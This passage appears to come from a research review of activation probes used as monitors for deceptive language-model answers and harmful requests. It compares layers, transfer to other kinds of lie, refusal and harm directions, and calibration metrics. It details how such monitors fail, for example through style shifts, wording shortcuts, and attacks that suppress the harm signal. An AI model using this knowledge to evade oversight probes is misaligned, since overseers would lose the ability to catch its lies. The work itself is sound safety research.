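Zolfaghari's controls point to a different explanation. Two further copies, trained on data unrelated to honesty, were just as easy to tell apart, with AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer on. Any additional training changes a model's activations, so a probe can score perfectly by recognising which copy produced them. Zolfaghari found that the direction for this "fingerprint" overlapped little with the honesty direction, but removing the fingerprint direction made the honesty probe somewhat less confident.

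On reworded questions, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, though the training setup for that test may have differed from the main experiment's, so the rewording might not explain the whole drop. The good calibration is little reassurance, because a probe that is almost always right and almost always certain on one dataset is well calibrated there but may not be on new wording. These results therefore give no good reason to have a deception monitor read from the first few layers.

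### Transfer to other kinds of lie

A deployed monitor will have to detect lies unlike those in its training data, so how well a probe transfers to new datasets matters more than its accuracy within one. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested transfer at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, 0.2 and 0.66 of the way through the network. They chose 0.2 because the probe in Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that open models wrote themselves, uses that depth, and 0.66 because Boxo and colleagues' results peaked there.

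They trained the probes on standard honest and deceptive examples, together with outright fabrications from another dataset, DolusChat. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In one, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In another, it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The other two involve hazardous subjects such as bioweapons, where the model either picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or denies knowing an answer it knows.

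Each cell in the table gives AUROC at depth 0.2, then at depth 0.66. For the middle and last columns, the probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies, reads the reply | Trained on other lies, reads the follow-up | Trained on the same dataset, reads the follow-up |
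|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answer on a hazardous subject | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denies hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

For the probes that read the reply, the deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie, much worse for the third, and no different for the fourth. On the third kind, lies about hazardous subjects, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31, which is as informative as 0.69 with the sign flipped. The activations at depth 0.66 therefore separated these lies from honest answers at least as well along the probe's direction, but with the lies on the "honest" side. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose surface features that the probe relies on for these lies, but that loss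 would pull AUROC toward 0.5, not far below it.

The probes in the last column support the same conclusion. They were trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on, and they scored at least 0.75 everywhere. On both kinds of hazardous lie, they scored slightly higher at the deeper layer than at the shallower one. One objection is that they read a different token position from the probes in the first column, and the follow-up question might bring out information that is hard to read in the reply. Results from the middle column largely answer this objection, because those probes read the same follow-up question at the same depths but were trained on other lies, and nearly all of them scored near or below chance. So at the follow-up question, at least, the probes failed because of their training data rather than because the information was missing.

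The evidence is limited to one model and two depths, without significance tests. In Gemma-2-27B, the reply probe, trained on a broader mix of lies and read at a depth of 0.67, scored 0.48 on wrong hazardous answers and 0.35 on denials of hazardous knowledge. The strong reversals in Mistral may therefore depend on the model or the training mix.

### What the reversal may be tracking

A high score within a dataset also doesn't show that the probe detects a belief. Al Zami and colleagues studied the same denials of hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.3-70B. In 125 of the 139 lies, the model claims not to know the answer. Honest replies make this claim less often, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

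This may explain the reversal between layers 20 and 40. A probe that gave every denial a high deception score would have an AUROC of about 0.916, and one that gave every denial a low score would have about 0.084. The actual AUROCs were close to these values, at 0.936 for layer 40 and 0.109 for layer 20. The layer 20 probe may score "I don't know" as honest, while the layer 40 probe may score it as deceptive. If so, the most dramatic effect of layer choice in this literature is largely due to the wording of the responses.

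To separate wording from knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true. They tested directions computed from role-play by subtracting the model's average activations when it played honest characters from its average when it played deceptive ones. At the middle layer, these directions separated the lies from the true replies no better than random directions might.

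Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a different direction. They had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, write 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in a fourth. So in at least some models, the middle layer contains evidence of whether the model knows the answer, which the role-play directions did not capture.

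Other studies also attribute probe failures more to the choice of direction than to the choice of layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Training on several styles brought the mean AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on unseen styles.

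The same paper argues that probes fail to transfer because different kinds of deception are represented along different directions, not because they are readable at different layers. If layers were the main problem, moving the probe to the right layer for the new kind of lie should fix it. A single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more directions recovered the signal.

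*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tries to find directions that transfer to new settings. It breaks the activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and has a language model judge which ones seem to represent deception in general. On an insider-trading test, training a probe on only those components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best possible selection of components. On a test of deliberate underperformance, it closed 25%. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to represent surface features of its training data.

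Detectors that use the whole network also do worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to classify whether they had just lied, using 12 settings in which the models themselves produced the lies. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training, but AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A fine-tuned model can draw on every layer, so a badly chosen layer cannot explain this gap.

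### Layer compared with other choices

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* gives the broadest comparison of layer with the other decisions in building a probe. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the training facts, the tokens and the layer. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. For a choice with several options, this share is

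$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{A}_j - \bar{A})^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}$$

where $A_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar{A}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{A}_j$ is the average of the $n_j$ probes that used option $j$.

The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, and the layer explained 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. On lies that models told under pressure about facts they knew, the baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and the best alternative prompt raised it to 0.697. On lies that models told about themselves, AUROC hardly changed, from 0.984 to 0.985.

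These percentages depend on which options the researchers compared, so they do not show that the layer is unimportant. In Gemma, the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which are depths of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.74. They tried none in the first 40% of the network or near the output. The prompts varied much more widely. The full set included descriptions of 16 kinds of deception and control prompts about jokes and role-play. Testing a wider range of layers would probably have given the choice of layer a larger share.

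The formula also averages over everything else, so a layer that helps with one kind of lie and hurts with another can appear to have no effect. In Moustafa and colleagues' results, the probes that read the reply have a mean AUROC over the four kinds of lie of 0.485 at depth 0.2 and 0.46 at depth 0.66. Applying the formula to those eight scores gives depth a share of 0.2%, even though depth changed the score by 0.33 for wrong answers on hazardous subjects. The kind of lie explains 86%, and the remaining 14% or so comes from depth having different effects on different kinds of lie.

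This resolves most of the apparent conflict over Llama-3.3-70B, because the choice of layer can matter little on average but a great deal for a particular kind of lie. The Gemma comparison was especially likely to miss such cases because its validation examples came from three datasets of fairly direct lies: a fictional scenario with an incentive to lie, explicit instructions to deceive, and a game of making false claims about oneself. None involved hazardous knowledge, where the largest reversals have appeared.

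Choosing a better layer also cannot fix training data in which honesty always coincides with some other property. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on examples that break these associations. In one test, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", uses the wrong brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", follows the instruction. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer as a lie.

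Of two further tests, one made false answers more likely than true ones, and the other had the model play a character with a false belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. If honesty and obedience always go together in the training and validation data, a sweep might select the layer where obedience, rather than honesty, is easiest to read. von Klinski and colleagues got their best overall results with a simple linear probe whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions.

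Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, adds that probes that rely on signs of inner conflict can miss a model that sincerely holds its harmful view.

Even for familiar lies, the layer with the highest AUROC may not be the best one for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that read layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of Gemini agents at work. The probe's AUROC for falsification was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

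Two layers could therefore both have an AUROC near 0.98 but catch very different shares of lies at a strict threshold. In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments, none of six detectors caught half the lies on any model at thresholds that flagged 1% of a dataset's honest answers. A sweep meant for deployment should compare layers at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use. *Telling FIBS* reads six layers rather than relying on one.

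### Whether different kinds of lie merge with depth

If deception were a single category that became more compressed with depth, fabrications, omissions and exaggerations would move closer together in later layers. Probes trained to tell them apart would do worse in those layers, but probes trained on one kind should transfer better to the others. Compression could therefore help a monitor that detects deception in general but hurt one that has to identify the kind.

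Some of Moustafa and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Between depths 0.2 and 0.66, transfer improved for false claims about the model itself and for denials of knowing the user's gender, although transfer to the denials only reached 0.56. The reversal for wrong answers on hazardous subjects doesn't fit. If those lies had merged with the fabrications in the training data, the probe would have scored them as more deceptive than honest answers, not less.

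The choice of training lies also still mattered at the deeper layer. Moustafa and colleagues added 1,000 examples of a single kind of lie, or of all three kinds, to the standard training data. At depth 0.66, probes trained with added fabrications transferred best to false claims about the model itself, while those trained with added omissions transferred best to both kinds of hazardous lie. For denials of knowing the user's gender, the best probe was trained on the standard data alone. Adding the mixture of all three kinds was never best. If the three kinds had merged into one category, the choice among them should have mattered much less.

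*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also found differences between kinds of lie in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. At layer 20, probes trained with instructions to evade a question gave similar scores to those trained with instructions to exaggerate or tell white lies. The probe for outright lies fell into a separate group with those for concealment and partial truth. This suggests that evasion and outright lying had not merged by the middle of the network. The researchers grouped the probes at only one layer, so their results cannot show whether the two kinds of lie became more or less alike across layers.

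Zolfaghari's measurements look more like categorical perception. The Fisher separation ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread within each group, grew with depth in all five models and reached 767 at layer 42 of Gemma-2-9B. But the two groups came from separately trained copies of a model. Every layer can add to the difference between the copies, so the ratio might grow with depth even if the copies' training had nothing to do with honesty.

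Accuracy declines slightly in the late layers of Boxo and colleagues' sweep, which is weak evidence for the other account, that late layers shift to predicting the next word. But the drop is too small to decide between the two accounts, especially without a finer label measured at the same positions.

DolusChat would allow a more direct test, because it contains about 65,000 examples divided roughly evenly among fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. At every layer, one probe could separate honest from deceptive replies and another could separate omissions from fabrications, with both reading the same token. If compression occurs, the second probe should get worse in later layers while the first stays accurate. The wording would need careful matching, since omissions and fabrications usually produce different text.

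## Reading harmful intent before the model decides whether to refuse

Harmful requests are easier to label than lies, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on what the model believes, and anyone who reads the reply can see whether the model refused. Researchers can therefore separate two things that a probe for harmful intent might detect: the model's representation that a request is harmful (recognition) and its commitment to refuse or comply (decision). The two usually go together, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The exception a monitor most needs to catch is a model that is about to help with something harmful.

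### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the signals for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the model's turn begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template. At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

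At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer were closer to the harmful cluster. At the last template token, they were closer to the cluster of answered requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused went from being closer to the harmless cluster to being closer to the cluster of refused requests. So within a few tokens, the activations went from grouping requests by harmfulness to grouping them by whether the model was about to refuse.

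Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction at each position. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones at the instruction's last token, and the refusal direction comes from the template. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

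This is good evidence that the first direction changes how the model represents the request. It is weaker evidence about the second, because "No" is a refusal word, and a direction that only made such words more likely would have the same effect. In comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers largely accept this and describe the refusal direction as a shallow signal that elicits refusal tokens.

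The harmfulness direction also has a weakness, because the vector at an instruction's last token depends partly on which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the same position and found that the identity of the last token explained its readings in 71 of 75 runs. Some signal remained, though. After the researchers subtracted the average reading for each last token, models trained with the same recipe still tended to agree on which requests scored high, with a mean correlation of 0.74.

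### Measuring what each layer adds

Zhao and colleagues separated recognition from decision mainly by position. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced both through the layers of 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, also taught to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

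Weng and colleagues studied the two vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, $a_\ell$ from attention and $m_\ell$ from the MLP. To measure recognition, they trained a separate linear probe on each added vector, instead of on the running total. They used 70 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar sentence structure for training and scored each probe by its AUROC on 30 other pairs.

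To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream at each step into scores for the next token, as if the network ended there. They then compared eight tokens that suggest a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight that suggest compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". If $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are the two sets and $z_v(h)$ is the logit of token $v$, the refusal evidence in a vector $h$ is

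$$\text{RES}(h) = \ln\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \ln\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the total probabilities of the two sets. The refusal-writing score of an MLP is the change in refusal evidence when its vector is added:

$$\text{RWS}^M_\ell = \text{RES}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell) - \text{RES}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)$$

If refusal tokens are twice as likely as compliance tokens before the addition and 20 times as likely after it, the score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Attention is scored the same way. Weng and colleagues subtract the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a layer that pushes every reply equally toward "Sorry" scores zero.

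The scores for successive additions sum to the total change in refusal evidence across the network. In a tuned model, every prompt ends with the same template token, so the vectors at that token start out identical. The score differences between harmful and harmless prompts therefore sum to the final gap in refusal evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs contribute 12.32 to this gap and attention contributes −0.05, so the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token are about 200,000 times higher for harmful prompts, on a geometric average.

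An important limitation of the score is that it measures only what a layer's vector already expresses in terms of output words. A middle layer could determine whether the model refuses, but represent that decision in some other form and score zero. The score would then misattribute the decision to the later layers that translate it into "Sorry".

### What post-training changes

Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve detection. In all 36 models, the probes did better on average with vectors from attention than with vectors from the MLPs, and the difference was largest in early layers. Early attention also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, while the MLPs had very little effect on this separation.

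Some of this follows from the architecture, because only attention can bring information about the request to the template token. The result for base models is more informative, because it shows that a model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts without refusal training.

Refusal writing changed much more. The total from the MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, while the total from attention rose in only 12. As a check, Weng and colleagues compared the MLPs' positive writing toward refusal with their writing toward random sets of tokens. The ratio was 1.10 in base models, which shows almost no preference for refusal, and 4.20 after post-training.

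Before post-training, the last quarter of the network accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing. An even spread over the layers would give about 25%, so the typical base model showed no late concentration. After post-training, the median rose to 64%.

However, this comparison changed the prompt format as well as the training. Weng and colleagues read the tuned models at the end of a chat template and the base models at the end of a plain prompt. In a control with six pairs, they gave both models in each pair the same plain text and read them at the same token.

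| Model | MLP refusal writing, base → tuned | Share from last quarter, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Refusal writing rose in all six pairs, so the claim that post-training strengthens it is well supported. The share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs. This shift toward late layers seems to depend on the chat format, but deployed models use that format, so a monitor's builder should still expect the shift in them.

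### Reasoning and the start of the answer

Six of the Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle than at the start or just before the answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that the task's details dilute the signal while the model works through them.

Refusal writing, by contrast, was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position just before the answer's first token. With reasoning switched off, the median there was still 13.94, so the jump does not require written reasoning. Weng and colleagues also found the jump with three other choices of refusal and compliance tokens in the two models where they tried them.

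These results suggest that a probe for upcoming refusals should work best just before the answer, while a probe for harmfulness can be used at many more positions. They don't show that the model postpones its decision until the answer begins. In the middle of a reasoning trace, the next token is rarely "Sorry" or "Sure", so the score would be low even if the model had just written that it ought to refuse.

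### Recognised and answered anyway

Recognizing that a request is harmful does not seem to settle whether a model refuses it, because changing later layers can have a large effect on refusals. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. It can skip only layers 17 to 32, so the first half of the network always runs. This version gave harmful responses to 41.67% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 8.33% for the ordinary model.

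Running the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, whereas running them only while it wrote the answer lowered it to 36.4%. So in this model, much of what produces a refusal happens in the second half of the network before the answer begins. However, part of the improvement came from a general tendency to refuse, because refusals of harmless requests also rose from 12% to 27.6% when the layers ran only for the prompt.

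Li and Harris also trained a linear probe for harmfulness at each layer, reading the last token of the input. The layer 16 probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe still classified the prompt as harmful, but the model gave a harmful answer. This shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Calculating a detection rate would require the total number of harmful answers and the number of false alarms.

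They then skipped or restored a single later layer while the model read the prompt. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. Most refusals therefore don't depend on any one of the layers tested, and the seven exceptions may be requests that were already close to the boundary between refusing and answering.

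The layers that mattered most came well before the end of the network. In a separate test, running layer 18 or layer 20 for the prompt cut harmful responses from 50.0% to 21.9%, while running layer 32 made no difference. The sample may have been as small as 32 prompts, which would fit these percentages. Layers 18 and 20 are at depths of about 0.6, whereas Weng and colleagues found most refusal writing in the last quarter.

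Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar gap in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. They took harmful requests that the model had been answering and added the harm direction to the activations at every step of generation. Adding it at layer 8 restored refusals in 93% of cases, compared with 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They infer that the model decides around layers 11 and 12, although the words of refusal come mostly from the last layer. The exact layer is uncertain because an edit to an earlier layer has more of the network left to act through, a problem that Cacioli's intervention on numbers shares. But both experiments suggest that the decision forms somewhat past the middle of the network and that late layers mainly put it into words.

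Weng and colleagues also tested the link between recognition and refusal by taking attention's additions at selected layers from a harmful prompt and inserting them while the model read a harmless one. In Gemma 4 12B, this raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored the original MLP additions in certain later layers, the number fell back to 16. In Qwen3.5-9B, the same edits had almost no effect on refusals. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs in Gemma removed 74% of the shift in refusal evidence, compared with 82% for the selected ones, so the decision is probably spread over many layers.

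### Harm or just its vocabulary

A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without detecting harm, because the two kinds usually differ in wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models. The probes were 94% to 99.9% accurate on prompts from the training datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The probes flagged only 23% to 46% of harmful prompts from a different dataset, and the first layer did worst in every model. Base models gave similar results.

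Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased those questions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had learned the typical form of a harmful question. Yet the same models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked whether the prompts were harmful. The models could evidently tell the difference, but the probes could fit their training data without learning to do so.

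The low accuracy on the new dataset partly reflects the choice of threshold. That dataset contained only harmful prompts, so accuracy there is the share that the probe flagged. The probe might still have scored most of them higher than harmless prompts. The threshold is a less convincing explanation for the flags on innocent questions.

This makes high scores in early layers poor evidence that the model has recognized harmful intent. Weng and colleagues matched the structure of their prompts, but a harmful prompt and its harmless partner must still differ in some words, and early attention could be carrying those words forward. Deeper layers seem to help when the wording is a less reliable sign of harm. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that probe accuracy on prompts altered by attackers rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

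*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides better evidence that models represent harm itself. It used prompts matched so closely that surface features gave an AUROC of only 0.54, while a harm probe reached 0.95. The result doesn't show which layer to read in a transformer, because the model tested, Falcon-Mamba-7B, has no attention layers.

### What a monitor would catch

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and answers 10, and it also refuses 20 of the 900 harmless ones. A probe that perfectly predicts refusals would flag 110 requests but none of the 10 that matter. It would still look like a good detector of harm. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests is

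$$0.9 \times 0.978 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.022 + 0.1 \times 0.978) \approx 0.94$$

A probe that perfectly recognised harm would flag all 100 harmful requests, though the model refuses 90 of them anyway. Those 90 alarms may still be useful, since they can show that a user keeps trying, but they would be a nuisance if each one went to a human reviewer. Flagging only requests that look harmful and that the model seems likely to answer would pick out exactly the 10 that it answers.

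Real probes fall between these extremes, but the example shows how a layer sweep can mislead. If the model refuses nearly every harmful request in the test data, the labels "harmful" and "will refuse" almost coincide, and the sweep may select a late layer where refusal is easiest to read. To prevent this, both the training and test data need to include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The developer should also report AUROC separately for the requests the model answers.

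Reading the instruction's last token rather than the template's should also help, although the influence of the last word needs checking. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that assigns each request to the nearer cluster at this position. On one family of disguised harmful requests to a Qwen model, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Further training that made models accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. A recognition probe might therefore still work on a model whose refusals someone has removed, where a refusal probe would be useless.

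Recognition of harm probably also varies less between languages than refusal does. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 at layer 11. But such models refuse less reliably outside English. Kompella and Mahajan found that a second model complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. A probe trained mostly on English might still detect many of the Indian-language requests in a middle layer, although Sarvam-30B's harm signal was stronger in English.

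Some attacks also suppress the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. At the prompt, the first kind suppressed only the refusal signal, the second only the harm signal, and the third both. During the reply, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds and weaker for the third. A monitor that also reads the reply could catch some attacks it missed at the prompt, but only after the model has begun to answer.

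Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models so that harmful prompts activate both directions together, which cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.7. The training also brought the two directions closer in the trained layers, so recognition and refusal probes on such a model would be more likely to fail on the same requests.

Weng and colleagues tested whether reading both signals helps. Their system uses the harmfulness signal from attention and the refusal signal from the MLPs to decide whether to add a reminder about safety or helpfulness to the prompt. They tested it mostly on requests that each model had previously handled wrongly, and averaged three error rates: harmful answers, refusals of ordinary requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. The average was 61.6% without reminders, 38.1% with the harmfulness signal alone,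 35.0% with the refusal signal alone and 30.3% with both, so each signal evidently contains information that the other lacks.

The best layers for recognition varied a lot between these models, from layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B to the last two of 40 in Qwen3-14B, so the middle of the network is only a starting point. The order of the recognition and refusal-writing layers is not evidence about how the models work, because the selection rule looked for refusal writing after the recognition layers.

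### Categorical perception or a change of task

Categorical perception would push harmful and harmless requests apart with depth and make requests within each group more alike. A harmful request that the model is about to answer would stay on the harmful side. If the network instead switches from understanding the request to producing a reply, that request should move to the side of the other requests the model answers.

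Zhao and colleagues observed that kind of move, which stretching a boundary cannot produce because stretching moves nothing across it. But they observed it between two token positions, so it shows a change of task along the prompt rather than from layer to layer.

Evidence about depth supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. Kompella and Mahajan found them nearly perpendicular at every layer of Sarvam-30B. Part of the disagreement may come from how the prompts were labeled. Chua and colleagues computed both directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, but at different tokens, while Kompella and Mahajan based the refusal direction on whether the model actually refused.

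*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between knowledge and behaviour. In Qwen3-1.7B, probes for whether an answer would be correct worked best in the middle of the network, while a probe that separated refusals from wrong answers improved steadily up to the last layer. Late layers may also encode the style of a refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing certain features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers changed some replies from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings about danger.

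Late layers can still carry the harmfulness signal after the task changes. Wang and colleagues' probes scored at least 99.5% on familiar data at the last layer, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found the signal strongest in late layers. Both results are ambiguous because a late probe trained to detect "harmful" might be detecting "will refuse". Li and Harris's 62 prompts are more useful because the model answered them instead of refusing. Harm was still readable at layer 20 at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by behaviour. The two findings are compatible because a linear probe can detect a signal that has little influence on which cluster is nearest.

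One measurement in Sarvam-30B is more direct evidence against categorical perception. Each of the model's later layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and sends every token to a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan identified the experts most associated with harm in each language. The overlap in these experts between English and the Indian languages fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18, no better than chance. For experts associated with the type of harm, a finer label, the overlap at layer 18 was still about three times chance. Under categorical perception, the finer label should have faded first. However, overlap measures whether languages share experts, not whether a probe could read either label.

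A change of task therefore fits the evidence better, but none of these experiments tests for compression within the harmful category. That would require requests that increase in severity by small steps. Compression could also affect the decision itself, since a model that has to start its reply with "Sorry" or "Sure" might turn a graded judgement of harm into something close to a yes or no.

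## Confidence probes and the loss of graded information

A yes-or-no monitor can be useful for detecting harmful requests but not for measuring confidence, because language models say they are confident in nearly all their answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B solve 5,000 maths problems and report after each one whether it was confident. It answered "yes" 97.5% of the time, and many of those answers were wrong. Someone deciding which answers to check needs to tell a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance, but a yes-or-no monitor labels both "confident".

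This makes confidence the hardest test of within-category compression. Most of the answers lie far from the boundary between "sure" and "unsure", where the compression should be strongest.

A probe can learn degrees of confidence from labels that only record whether each answer was right. Minimising the logistic loss pushes the probe's output toward the share of answers with similar activations that are right. If that share is 60%, the loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.6.

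### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by predicted probability, often ten of them, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the fraction of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average predicted probability. If a probe gives 80% to a hundred answers and 70 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.10.

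The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model gives two equally large groups of answers, one 60% correct and the other 95% correct. A probe on a layer that keeps the groups apart can assign each group its true accuracy. On a layer that merges them completely, the probe can do no better than assign 77.5% to every answer. The middle row below is for a layer that partly merges them, so the probe puts one in five answers in the wrong group.

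| Layer | Best predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups separate | 60% and 95% | 0 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| Groups partly merged | 67% and 88% | 0 | 0.163 | 0.65 |
| Groups merged | 77.5% | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 |

ECE is zero in every row because answers assigned 77.5% confidence are right 77.5% of the time. The Brier score, however, rises when graded information is lost. For a perfectly calibrated probe with overall accuracy $A$, it equals $A(1-A)$ minus the variance of the predictions, so it is highest, at $A(1-A)$, when every prediction is the same.

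A service might accept answers with confidence above 90% and send the rest to a human. If the groups were separate, it could accept half of these answers, with an error rate of 5%. If they were merged, it would have to review every answer or tolerate an error rate of 22.5%.

A layer with a low ECE may contain nothing useful about individual answers. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, make the same point about probes that score near chance, and prefer the Brier score for comparing calibration across layers. Many other studies report only ECE and AUROC.

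### Predicting whether an answer is right

Depending on the study, a confidence probe may predict whether the model's answer is correct, the confidence the model states in words, or the probability it assigns to its own answer. The best layer to probe can differ among these targets.

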